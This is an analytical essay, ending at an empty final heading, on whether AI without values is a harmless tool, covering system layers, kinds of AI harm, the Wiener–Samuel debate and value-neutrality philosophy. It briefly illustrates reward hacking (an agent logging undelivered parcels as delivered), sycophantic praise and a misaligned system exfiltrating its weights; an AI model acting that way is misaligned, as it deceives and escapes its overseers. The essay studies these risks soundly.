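# Is an intelligence without values a harmless tool?

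## What the claim says and what its terms mean

The tool view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the position that intelligence has no values or motives of its own, so an intelligent machine is harmless in itself and the danger lies only in the products people build with it and the people who use them. The dispute goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel disagreed about whether a machine could have aims of its own. It now matters to lawmakers too, because a legislature that accepts the tool view has reason to regulate what people do with AI, in hiring or medical diagnosis for example, but little reason to regulate the AI itself.

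People who hold the view often call AI amoral, meaning that it, like a kitchen scale, has no moral values, good or bad. Immoral means having bad values or acting on them, as a shopkeeper does by tampering with a scale.

Few writers set out every step of the argument. In full it runs:

1. Intelligence is an ability to model the world and solve problems. It contains no values or motives.
2. What has no motives starts nothing. It needs an application or a person to supply a goal and a way to act.
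3. So every harm comes from an application or a person.
4. What is never the source of harm is harmless.
5. So law should govern uses and leave the algorithm alone.

Edge's short essay *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* contains nearly all of this except the legal conclusion. According to the essay, engineers could build an AI by joining together programs for separate tasks or by copying the workings of the human brain. Human values come mostly from billions of years of evolution, above all from the need to survive and reproduce. A machine built either way would lack that history, so it would have whatever values its builders chose. Even intelligent weapons would "simply carry out the intentions of their creators", and would threaten humanity no more than existing weapons do.

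For step 1, Bruiger (2021) similarly argues in *The Value Alignment Problem* that goal-seeking is rooted in desire and feeling, which reason alone does not supply. His example for step 3 is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Someone could order it to improve its chess by taking over the internet, and a catastrophe might follow. But Bruiger says that would be "an insane human decision", not the machine's. The neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins likens intelligence to a map, which has no motives. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng likens an AI model to an electric motor, which is as safe or dangerous as the machine someone builds around it.

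### The layers of an AI system

"The algorithm" in step 5 is ambiguous because it could refer to more than one layer of an AI product.

The lowest layer is the learning algorithm, a general procedure for finding patterns in data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in current systems. A neural network consists of many simple processing nodes in layers, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between them. The network produces an output for each example it receives, and when the output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better. Repeating this over a very large number of examples is called training, and it produces the trained model, which is the network with its final weights.

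The large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots are trained in two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Post-training then refines the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs and receives positive feedback for the desirable ones and negative feedback for the rest. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded kind of output more likely. The feedback may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is correct. "Reward" here means a score, and does not imply that the model enjoys receiving it.

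Step 1 is easier to grant for the learning algorithm than for the trained model. The same algorithm could produce a chess player or a tumour detector, and nothing in it favours either. A post-trained model does favour some outputs over others, because people worked hard to make it do so. The Cosmos magazine article *Dark intentions* offers AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, as an example of a capable system without dangerous intentions. The program only maximises its estimate of the probability of winning the current game, but that is still a narrow goal, and it is inside the system. A defender of step 1 therefore has to mean that intelligence contains no goals except those that people put there.

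The scaffold is the layer above the model, the software that feeds the model inputs, runs its outputs as actions and returns the results. The next layer is the application, a product for a particular purpose, and the last is the user. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

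European law makes a similar distinction. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, as given in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. This resembles step 2 but supports a weaker claim, because defining a system does not settle where a harm begins, and the Act places duties on providers of models as well as providers of systems.

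The line is also hard to apply. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found the boundary ambiguous across them. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, and that everything else, including the interface, belongs to the system. Their three real disputes show what can turn on this:

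- In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because it found that components they had added elicited the behaviour. A defender of the tool view could hardly ask for a better case.
- In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the model behind it. OpenAI added disclosures to the service and the authority let it return. Whatever the model had absorbed from the data may have stayed in the weights, where a remedy aimed at the application did not reach.
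- Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. When regulators objected, it answered that its algorithm was neutral and technically separate from its database. It went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia, although Sun and colleagues attribute that mainly to differences in privacy law.

A simpler, invented example with all the layers is a program that finds the cheapest route between a set of addresses. Its learning algorithm adjusts weights until the network's predicted cost for each stretch of road, at each hour, matches the records of past journeys. The trained model is the resulting set of numbers. A scaffold passes it the day's addresses, adds up the predicted costs for different orders of visits and selects the lowest total. A delivery firm builds an application on top with a screen and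 a parcel list, and its dispatcher is the user. A burglar builds another with a list of houses whose owners are on holiday, and is the user. The two cases differ only in the application and the user. The learning algorithm, weights and scaffold are the same, so inspecting them would not reveal which of the two was using the program.

### Tools and agents

The route program as described is a tool, because it displays a route and a person decides whether to drive it. Suppose the firm extends the scaffold so that the program sends instructions to the vans, monitors traffic and reassigns parcels through the day, without anyone approving each change. This may leave the model itself unchanged, but it makes the program an agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step.

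AISafety.info's introductory page *AI may pursue goals* similarly distinguishes tools, which can take broad directions and fill in the details and which people can use for good or ill, from agents, which operate autonomously and may have goals of their own. The European Commission notes that the AI Act does not define agents as a separate category. An agent typically consists of a general-purpose model with some form of interface, so the rules for models and systems already cover it.

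Bruiger defines an agent much more strictly, as a self-producing, self-maintaining system whose one final goal is its own existence. The only true agents we know, in his view, are organisms, so the dispatch program is not an agent. This helps defend step 1 but does little for step 3, which also requires that a system falling short of Bruiger's standard does harm only when somebody tells it to. He does not claim to have shown this. He leaves open what threats a superintelligence that is not an agent could pose, and he concedes a "tricky part" where the program is a neural network whose workings nobody knows except through its outputs.

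Step 2 still holds in one sense when the tool becomes an agent, because the firm supplied the goal of cheap delivery, but the firm no longer supplies the means. Even the goal may be less definite than step 2 suggests. The AI Act's definition of an AI system, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so an objective can count without appearing in any instruction.

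### Three meanings of "harmless"

Much of the argument's force comes from the word "harmless" in step 4, which can mean that a thing has no malice, that it does no damage unless someone directs it to, or that its existence adds no risk.

Most statements of the tool view establish, at most, that AI lacks malice. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat*, a typical example, argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, does not give a machine intent or wants, and that a malevolent AI would need intent as well as an understanding of human goals and behaviour. Even if this is right, a machine without intent could still be dangerous, as a flood is.

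The claim that AI does no damage unless directed goes further, and step 2 gives it some support, since a file of weights on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it. But "directed" may mean either set to work on some task or told to do damage. Steps 1 and 2 show at most that someone has to set the system to work, not that it does damage only when told to.

Adding no risk is a different kind of property because it depends on comparing two states of the world. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A technology adds no risk only if the expected harm with it is no greater than the expected harm without it.

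Suppose the burglar can reach four empty houses in a night when he plans by hand, and six when he uses the route program. He is to blame for all six burglaries, as step 3 requires, but two of them would not have happened without the program. Steps 1 to 3 identify the source of each harm in H₁ but don't determine the size of H₁ − H₀.

Step 4 needs that difference to be zero, or at least negligible, because step 5 is about what lawmakers can safely ignore. They can safely ignore a thing if its presence makes no difference to how much harm occurs, but its lacking malice or waiting for instructions doesn't show that. Step 4 therefore moves from a claim about where harms originate to a claim about how many there will be, and none of the earlier steps establishes the second claim.

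A defender can make the weaker claim that the Edge essay itself concludes with, that intelligent weapons would be no worse than the weapons we have. Knives and cars also add risk, and a defender may say that society accepts them for their benefits and punishes their misuse. This position is more plausible, but it rests on estimates of how much harm AI adds and how well each kind of law would prevent it, and depends little on the absence of motives. If it is right, step 5 could be good advice even if step 4 is false.

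### Four kinds of harm

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, group AI risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Adapted to the route program, their groups are these:

- Misuse is harm that a person brings about on purpose with an AI, as the burglar does.
- An accident, which they call a mistake, is harm that neither the user nor the developer intended and that the system had no means of recognising, as when the program sends a heavy lorry over a weak bridge that is missing from its data.
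- Misalignment is a system's pursuing something its developers and users did not want, as when a dispatch agent, rewarded for parcels recorded as delivered, learns to record them while they are still in the van.
- Structural harm arises from how many people and institutions use a technology, though none of them intends it, as when thousands of drivers, each on the cheapest route, fill a narrow street beside a school.

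Misalignment and misuse can overlap. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company.

Misuse fits step 3 but casts doubt on step 4, because although a person chose the harm, how much he can do depends on what the system can do. Shah and colleagues worry that AI could give a single user weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, and so increase the number of people able to cause severe harm.

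Accidents mainly challenge step 3. A defender can fairly reply that the fault lies with whoever used the system in a setting where it lacked the information it needed. Shah and colleagues give this reply some support, since they hold that nobody can judge the risk of mistakes without looking at the setting in which people deploy the system. Their example is a joke about death that would be funny in most company, told to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it. The reply works less well for a defect in the model itself. If a hundred firms build on the same route model, the missing bridge affects all hundred applications, and it seems strange to call it a separate fault of each one.

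Misalignment is a reason to doubt steps 1 and 2, and therefore step 3, which depends on them. Shah and colleagues treat it as a property of the AI system itself, unlike the other three kinds of harm. It arises when the training signal rewards the wrong thing, or when the signal is consistent with several goals and the system learns one that nobody intended. They call a system misaligned if it produces harmful outputs for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor present in the system or its training that the system could in principle predict, so a system can be misaligned without desiring anything. Their examples include a lending model that rejects applicants because they belong to a minority, and an assistant that praises an argument because the user has said he likes it.

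The defender must either call such things defects rather than motives, or trace every defect back to the developers who set the rewards. The first reply preserves step 1, but it means a harm can begin in a system without motives, so step 3 no longer follows. The second preserves step 3, but only by counting results that no developer wanted or foresaw as harms that come from a person. It also directs attention to the model's training, which, under step 5, the law should leave alone.

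Fixing misalignment does not remove the risk of misuse, and may increase it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future AI agents with general intelligence would pose catastrophic risks if misaligned, and would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by people if aligned. They think alignment could in principle avoid this tradeoff, but that many current techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse. On their account, the obedient machine that the tool view describes is itself dangerous, because people could use it to do catastrophic harm.

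Structural harm is a problem for step 3 because it has no single source. Shah and colleagues define it as harm that would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. The drivers beside the school caused the congestion together, so a defender can read "a person" in step 3 as "people". Step 5 is then harder to apply, because each journey is lawful and harmless on its own, and a rule about particular uses would not forbid any of them. But the town could close the street to through traffic without changing the program, so the example does not support regulating the model either.

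## 1960: Wiener and Samuel dispute whether a machine can have aims of its own

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. By the 1950s people commonly shortened this to the claim that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. Anyone who accepts this claim already accepts most of the tool view, because if people put everything into the machine, they also put in any harm that comes out.

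Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1950 he had himself called machines "helpless by themselves". In the passage that *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes, he worried that some people would use them to control everyone else. Ten years later he wanted the public to reject the saying "in its entirety". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, he argued that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations, and can be dangerous when they do. His main evidence was the performance of programs that learned to play checkers (draughts). Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best known of these programs, replied in *Science* on 16 September.

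### The checkers program

The program looked a few moves ahead and gave a score to each position it could reach. As Samuel explained in IBM's research journal in 1959, the score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as how freely one side can move, and each w is that feature's weight. The program calculated this score for the positions at the end of its search, then worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply that lowered the score most. It made the move with the best result.

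Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, 16 of them in use at any time, and left the program to find each feature's weight and even whether it counted for or against a player. The program scored a position directly, then scored the game again after the next exchange of moves by looking ahead from the new position. Δ is the later score minus the earlier one. If Δ was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it deserved more weight and those that had lowered it deserved less. The program kept a running record of how often each feature's contribution had the same sign as Δ, and set the weights from that record. A feature that repeatedly had the weakest record went to the back of the reserve list, and another replaced it.

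The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. When Alpha did well enough, Beta took over Alpha's weights. The program's play was "extremely poor" in the first seven of 28 test games, but by the end people were describing it as a better-than-average player. In a second series, it took 13 or 14 games to detect that many features had started with the wrong sign. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to beat its programmer.

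*Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, rates the later versions of Samuel's checkers program as good but not expert. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program created a false impression that checkers was "solved", which led researchers largely to ignore the game for more than 25 years.

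Samuel did not let the program change the piece-advantage term, which he described as one of the instructions that defined the task. If the term's sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the object is to lose one's pieces. Learning could then only make it better at losing them.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener reported that learning programs could clearly outplay their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People who had played them found originality in their tactics, and even in the weights they settled on. He inferred that the programs had escaped from the "completely effective control" of their makers. In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), he considered the obvious objection that the designer had built all this in. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but pointed out that a designer who had foreseen all the machine's new habits should have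 beaten it easily.

Wiener then argued that when a machine revises its own policy, its designer and operator lose sight of many of the stages by which it reaches a conclusion. He granted that people could, in principle, understand any machine they built, but they might not work out what it had been doing until long after it had finished.

Wiener also argued that an off switch is not enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. An operator may likewise have the power to stop a machine but lack the information he needs to know that he should. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener noted that even if the library had held the spell to stop the broom, the boy might have drowned while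 looking it up.

The broom follows the boy's instructions, and the bottle factory in Wiener's other example follows its owner's. The owner programs it for maximum productivity, and it may bankrupt him with bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine has not malfunctioned, and nobody has misused it. The owner wanted profit but specified output, and for most of the factory's life more output had probably meant more profit.

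Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Its builders could not train it on real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave no one alive, so they would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that such a computer could "win the war technically and destroy everything".

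Wiener concluded from these cases that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to step in, they had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) presents this as an early description of what AI ethicists now call the value alignment problem. Under Wiener's rule, people still supply the machine's purpose.

Wiener also argued from slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave to be intelligent, and therefore useful, but also subservient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines improved, he argued, they would come closer to dominating people, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century.

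### Samuel's reply

Samuel called his article a refutation. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. The intentions a machine seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer" (quoted in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Today in Science History).

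In using the phrase "subsidiary intentions", Samuel concedes that a program can appear to have aims its programmer did not directly give it. If the checkers program settles on a large weight for freedom of movement, it will look to an opponent as if it wants room to manoeuvre. Samuel never told it to seek room. He put freedom of movement on a list, left its weight open, and wrote a rule for finding weights. The apparent intention is subsidiary because it serves the aim he did set, and derived because his rule produced it from the record of play.

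But "derived" may mean that the programmer would recognise the new aim as part of what he wanted, or only that his rules led to it. Samuel's account guarantees no more than the weaker of these. Consider the bottle factory in the month after the warehouse fills up. Making another thousand bottles is a subsidiary intention in exactly his sense, since it follows from maximum productivity by the rules of the program. The owner would be horrified by it. So Samuel's description of machines allows for aims that no person holds, provided that they descend from an aim that somebody does hold. (Which aims would descend from almost any starting goal is a question that other writers took up after 2008.)

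Samuel also argued that anyone who thinks a machine can act without instructions on how to proceed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He evidently expected his readers to reject both, but some of his colleagues accepted something close to the second. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers of AI, thought a person was no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience programs him after that. If they were right, having a program would not by itself show that a machine lacks a will, because people would have both programs and wills. Samuel's denial that machines have wills therefore depends on a view of human will that he asserts in this passage but does not defend.

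### Samuel's later comments

Samuel did not change his mind. In the abstract of his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told Burck that programs would one day direct machines to modify their own rules and to design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. Showing them how would require people to understand more than they did then, so people would stay on top. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of its makers. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain's connections was about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night.

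This argument assumes that people must understand a skill before they can give it to a machine, and Samuel's own program is evidence against that. He wrote in 1959 that some of the concepts checkers experts seemed to use had eluded his attempts to define them. He did not know the right weights for the features his program used to score positions, or in many cases whether those weights should be positive or negative. But he knew how to make a program improve, and this was enough to produce one that beat him. In 1959 he also set aside a different approach, rewarding and punishing a randomly connected network, because he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. Today's models are much closer to that approach, and their builders do not write a list of features as Samuel did.

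In 1981, long after Wiener's death, Samuel drafted comments on a calmer paper that Wiener had written in 1952. Wiener had said there that the danger of machines was not an independent will but "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In a 3 March draft of *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) contrasted this with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" and called the later fears "largely unjustified". In a version saved the next day, Samuel (1981) added that the 1952 conclusion "is still valid", and elsewhere in the same file he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

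This is a reasonable judgment of the intervening twenty years, in which computers had done a great deal of good and no learning machine had started a war. It answers Wiener's rule less well, because the rule concerns machines that people cannot correct in time, and few machines before 1981 both learned and acted on the world without waiting for a person.

### Will and danger

Even if Samuel is right that a machine has no will, Wiener can be right that it is dangerous. The bottle factory, the broom and the war machine could all do harm without a will. Harm requires only an objective that leaves out something the owner cares about and a machine that pursues it faster than he can notice and intervene. Samuel told Burck that the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He meant that there was nothing superior about it,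 but this speed supports Wiener's argument, because people cannot check such a machine as it works.

Samuel's 1959 paper contains a small example of a badly stated objective. The learning procedure tried to make the program's earlier scores agree with its later ones. In a footnote, Samuel observed that a program could meet this standard by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly but would not measure how good a position was. He prevented this by forcing the piece-advantage term into every score. The footnote illustrates Wiener's problem, but it also supports Samuel, because a programmer who foresaw the fault was able to remove it.

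Wiener overstated what Samuel's program showed. Samuel could no longer predict its play, but he largely kept control of it, since he could stop it, change its settings by hand or restore an earlier state, and it usually took about half a minute to move. Its actions affected only the game. The danger in Wiener's other cases comes partly from what people connect the machine to, and a defender of the tool view can fairly say that this part of the danger lies in how the machine is used.

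Samuel's claim that machines have no will is strongest against Wiener's slavery argument. A Greek slave dominated his master because he had purposes of his own, and a machine without any would have no reason to do the same. But a less dramatic problem remains, because a master who cannot follow his servant's reasoning cannot tell whether he is getting what he asked for.

Wiener and Samuel were closer on the question of blame than Samuel's tone suggests. Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that machines would not declare war unless people set things up so that they could, and that if people failed to stay smarter than their machines, the result would be suicide, not assassination. The same magazine quoted Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT. He compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. The comparison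 does not fit Wiener's factory owner well, because he has a lawful purpose, has no wish to hurt anyone, and is the one who goes bankrupt.

Wiener's factory case is compatible with step 3 of the tool view if a careless instruction counts as harm coming from a person. It contradicts step 4, because the machine adds a risk that an ordinary factory, with a foreman who can see the warehouse, would not. How it bears on step 5 depends on who wrote the objective. The owner chose maximum productivity himself, so a rule about how people run factories could cover his mistake. In the checkers program, the objective was part of Samuel's code, and an error in it would have reached everyone who ran the program, whatever they meant to use it for.

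## 1980 to 2021: Philosophers dispute whether tools are morally neutral

When Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, he assumed that a knife is neither good nor bad in itself, and that only its uses can be. The general version of this idea, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis, holds that artefacts, the objects people make to perform functions, have no moral or political value in themselves. If that is true of every artefact, it is true of AI, and defenders of the tool view hardly need a theory of intelligence. Many scientists and engineers accept the thesis, while most philosophers of technology reject it.

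### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Joseph Pitt (2014) defended the thesis most thoroughly, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*. He defined a value as a person's or group's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates them to act. On this definition, a bridge has no values, because it doesn't prefer one state of the world to another and nothing motivates it.

Pitt also challenged his opponents to point to the values in an object. Suppose a racist planner made a road bridge too low for buses. The plans give the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asked why anyone should call the height a human value but not the depth. He saw only bricks, stones and pavement in the finished bridge. People also see different things in the same object. A university president may see a football stadium as a symbol of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional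 career, and Pitt asked whose values the stadium was supposed to contain.

Pitt allowed that technology is value-laden in one sense, but thought this trivial because all human decisions involve weighing one value against another. For example, engineers who choose between a proven way of casting a concrete ceiling and a cheaper, less certain one have to weigh safety against cost, and the ceiling reflects their choice. Pitt also worried about responsibility. He argued that machines don't make anyone do anything, and that people who blame them are excusing themselves.

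Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), replies that a value can be present where few people notice it. Bars between the seats of a city bench stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most passers-by never wonder why the bars exist. He also compares values to money. Whether a piece of paper is a five-dollar bill depends on shared beliefs, but it is still a fact, not one person's opinion. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, add that Pitt takes his opponents too literally. When most of them say a design carries a value, they mean that the design alone gives good reason to expect its use to produce results in line with that value.

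These replies address the demand to find a value in the brickwork, but no bench has a value if a value must be an endorsement. Miller thinks this definition settles the dispute in advance. He prefers to define a value as anything that provides a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others. The choice of definition makes little practical difference for benches but more for AI systems, many of which people build to rank things.

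### Winner and the low bridges

Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argued that artefacts can be political in two ways. One is by requiring a certain kind of authority, or at least fitting it much better than any other, and Winner gave nuclear power as an example. *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges 1999) summarises his argument as the claim that a society cannot choose nuclear plants and also preserve democratic forms. Many democracies have run nuclear plants for decades, so that claim is hard to believe. It is more plausible that plutonium, unlike a windmill, calls for guards and secrecy whatever its owners' politics.

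Winner also argued that a particular design can settle a political question. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about two hundred low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the edge of the road. According to Winner, he did this to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black New Yorkers who would have taken a bus to the beach.

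The evidence for this is thin. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Joerges found that Caro relied on two interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He also pointed out that American parkway rules already banned buses and lorries, apparently with one exception near Washington. Other roads and a railway served Long Island, and higher bridges would have been very expensive.

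More recent work gives Caro some support. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella, in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017), compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time and found that Moses's were substantially lower. The ban on buses can't easily explain the difference, since it applied to the other parkways too. But because of the ban, the bridges shut out few buses that could lawfully have used the parkway. They would have mattered more if the ban had ended, because a legislature can repeal a rule much faster than it can replace two hundred bridges.

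Winner's general point holds even if the history is wrong, because a planner could do what Caro says Moses did. Drivers could use the road blamelessly, and the buses still could not pass. The harm would come from a person, as step 3 of the tool view requires, but that person would be the designer. A law that covered only how people use the road, as step 5 recommends, would not apply to the designer.

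### Morrow: good people and bad results

David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, states the neutrality thesis in a form that is harder to refute. In this version, a new technology can have bad consequences on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences that affect how they use it, or if decent people use it in ignorance. A preference is vicious if merely having it deserves condemnation, like wanting to hurt an innocent person. Even the Nazi gas chambers do not refute this version, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences.

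Morrow gives the best argument for the thesis that technology is morally neutral before attacking it. On this argument, an invention affects the world only through people's use of it or their reactions to its possible use. If a user knowingly brings about a bad result, he must have wanted something bad, so his preferences are at fault. If he didn't know, his ignorance is at fault. Either way, nothing is left to attribute to the technology.

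His reply uses ordinary microeconomics. When an invention reduces the money, time or effort that something takes, people do more of it. His example is Iris, who lives three hours from New York and can see a Broadway show or a play at her local theatre. Suppose (the figures are invented) that Broadway is worth 10 points to her and the local play 6, and that she subtracts 1 point for each hour of travel. With three hours of travel each way, Broadway comes to 10 − 6 = 4, so she stays local. A fast train then cuts the journey to an hour each way, and Broadway comes to 10 − 2 = 8. She now goes to Broadway, though her tastes haven't changed and nobody has forced her.

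The same mechanism can leave everyone worse off. Industrial equipment makes it easy to catch more fish than a fishery can replace. In a fishery with a hundred boats, each boat might gain $1,000 by overfishing but destroy $5,000 of future catch, a loss that all hundred boats share equally. A captain who overfishes gains $1,000 and bears $50 of the damage he does, so he is $950 better off whatever the others do. If every captain reasons this way, each gains $1,000 and loses $5,000.

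The fishery can collapse without any captain wanting it to. Each may foresee the collapse and also see that his own restraint wouldn't prevent it. The argument for neutrality fails here because it considers users one at a time and equates foreseeing a bad result with wanting it.

Morrow's other cases can arise with just one person. People tend to give too much weight to rewards that come soon. Television entertains them immediately, so it can draw them away from learning an instrument, which is often frustrating at first but worth more to them in the long run.

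A defender of the neutrality thesis can answer that selfishness and impatience are vices. Morrow doubts that morality demands constant sacrifice, particularly when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing, and he regards impatience as a minor fault. He adds that even if these are vices, nearly everyone has them. Blaming them for a technology's effects is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on people's susceptibility to poison. A thesis that holds only for people without these vices is of little use to lawmakers, who have to legislate for people who have them.

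So bad results don't require bad users, and step 4 is false of industrial fishing equipment. But Morrow does not claim that step 5 is therefore false too. He warns that the effects of inventions are very hard to predict, and that penalising inventors for those effects would discourage invention. A government could protect the fishery by limiting each boat's catch, which is a rule about how the equipment is used.

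### Purposes that come with the design

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that a thing can embody a value because of what it is for. A sea dike's function is to protect land from flooding, and in the passage Miller quotes, they say this can hardly be distinguished from the value of safety. On their account, the dike therefore embodies safety, whereas a knife doesn't embody murder or cookery, because its function is to cut and any good or evil that results is a separate matter.

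Miller offers a test for harder cases. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and nothing else could reasonably justify those features. His gravest example, taken from the philosopher Eric Katz, is the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. An ordinary crematorium would have no reason for such a design.

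Miller replies to Pitt's charge of triviality by arguing that objects outlast the decisions behind them. The New York subway, for example, has many staircases and few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people, but the city would now have to dig up much of it to do so. Pitt could accept this and still say that a staircase has lasting effects but no values. Pitt and Miller would then disagree mostly about the word "values", since both would agree that a design can determine who benefits long before a particular user arrives.

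Miller thinks more depends on it. If the furnaces are neutral, an engineer asked to build them may weigh their possible good uses against the bad, but if they embody evil, he should refuse without weighing anything. Miller also quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that he had exploited technicians' "often blind devotion" to their work, and that technology's apparent neutrality had left them without scruples. Speer's account gives engineers a good reason to ask moral questions about what they build, but it doesn't show that the neutrality thesis is false.

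Philosophers also disagree about the unintended effects of design. Van de Poel holds that a technology embodies a value only if its designers intended it to, whereas critics such as Michael Klenk and Fabio Tollon think it is enough for the design to make the effect likely. Miller mentions a Hewlett-Packard camera that, in a 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but not a black man's. Presumably nobody at the company intended this, so the two sides would classify the camera differently. Their disagreement doesn't affect step 4, which is a claim about harm, because the camera fails the man either way.

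### The gun and the three meanings of "harmless"

A gun is harmless if "harmless" means only "without malice", and nobody in this debate thinks that guns have motives. Even Peter-Paul Verbeek, who holds that agency in a shooting belongs to the gun and the gunman together, does not deny that the gunman is responsible.

A gun may do damage even when nobody directs it to. Guns occasionally go off when dropped, but otherwise they fire only when someone pulls the trigger. A child who finds a loaded pistol may pull the trigger without meaning to hurt anyone. If the shot kills someone, the gun killed because the child used it, though nobody directed it to kill.

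The slogan is true whether or not guns add risk, so it can't be used to settle whether they do. Imagine a town where 200 quarrels turn violent every year. Without guns, 1 in 100 of them ends in a death, which makes 2 deaths. With guns, 1 in 20 does, which makes 10, so H₁ − H₀ = 8. If guns also deterred enough attackers to save more than eight lives, the difference would be negative and the town would be safer with them. In all of these cases people do the killing, as the slogan says.

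This calculation assumes that guns don't change the number of quarrels, and some writers doubt that. An essay published by Santa Clara University grants that people do the killing, but argues that owning a gun can gradually incline a person to act in certain ways. Verbeek says that a gun makes the person holding it a potential gunman. Miller is wary of arguing from how it feels to carry a gun, because people's experiences differ so much. He carried an M-16 for about three years of military service, and it felt like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero and expected to pull the trigger sooner or later. If Canada's experience is common, guns also add quarrels. But the case against step 4 doesn't depend on this, because deaths can rise even if people's intentions stay the same.

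### Does the debate carry over to AI?

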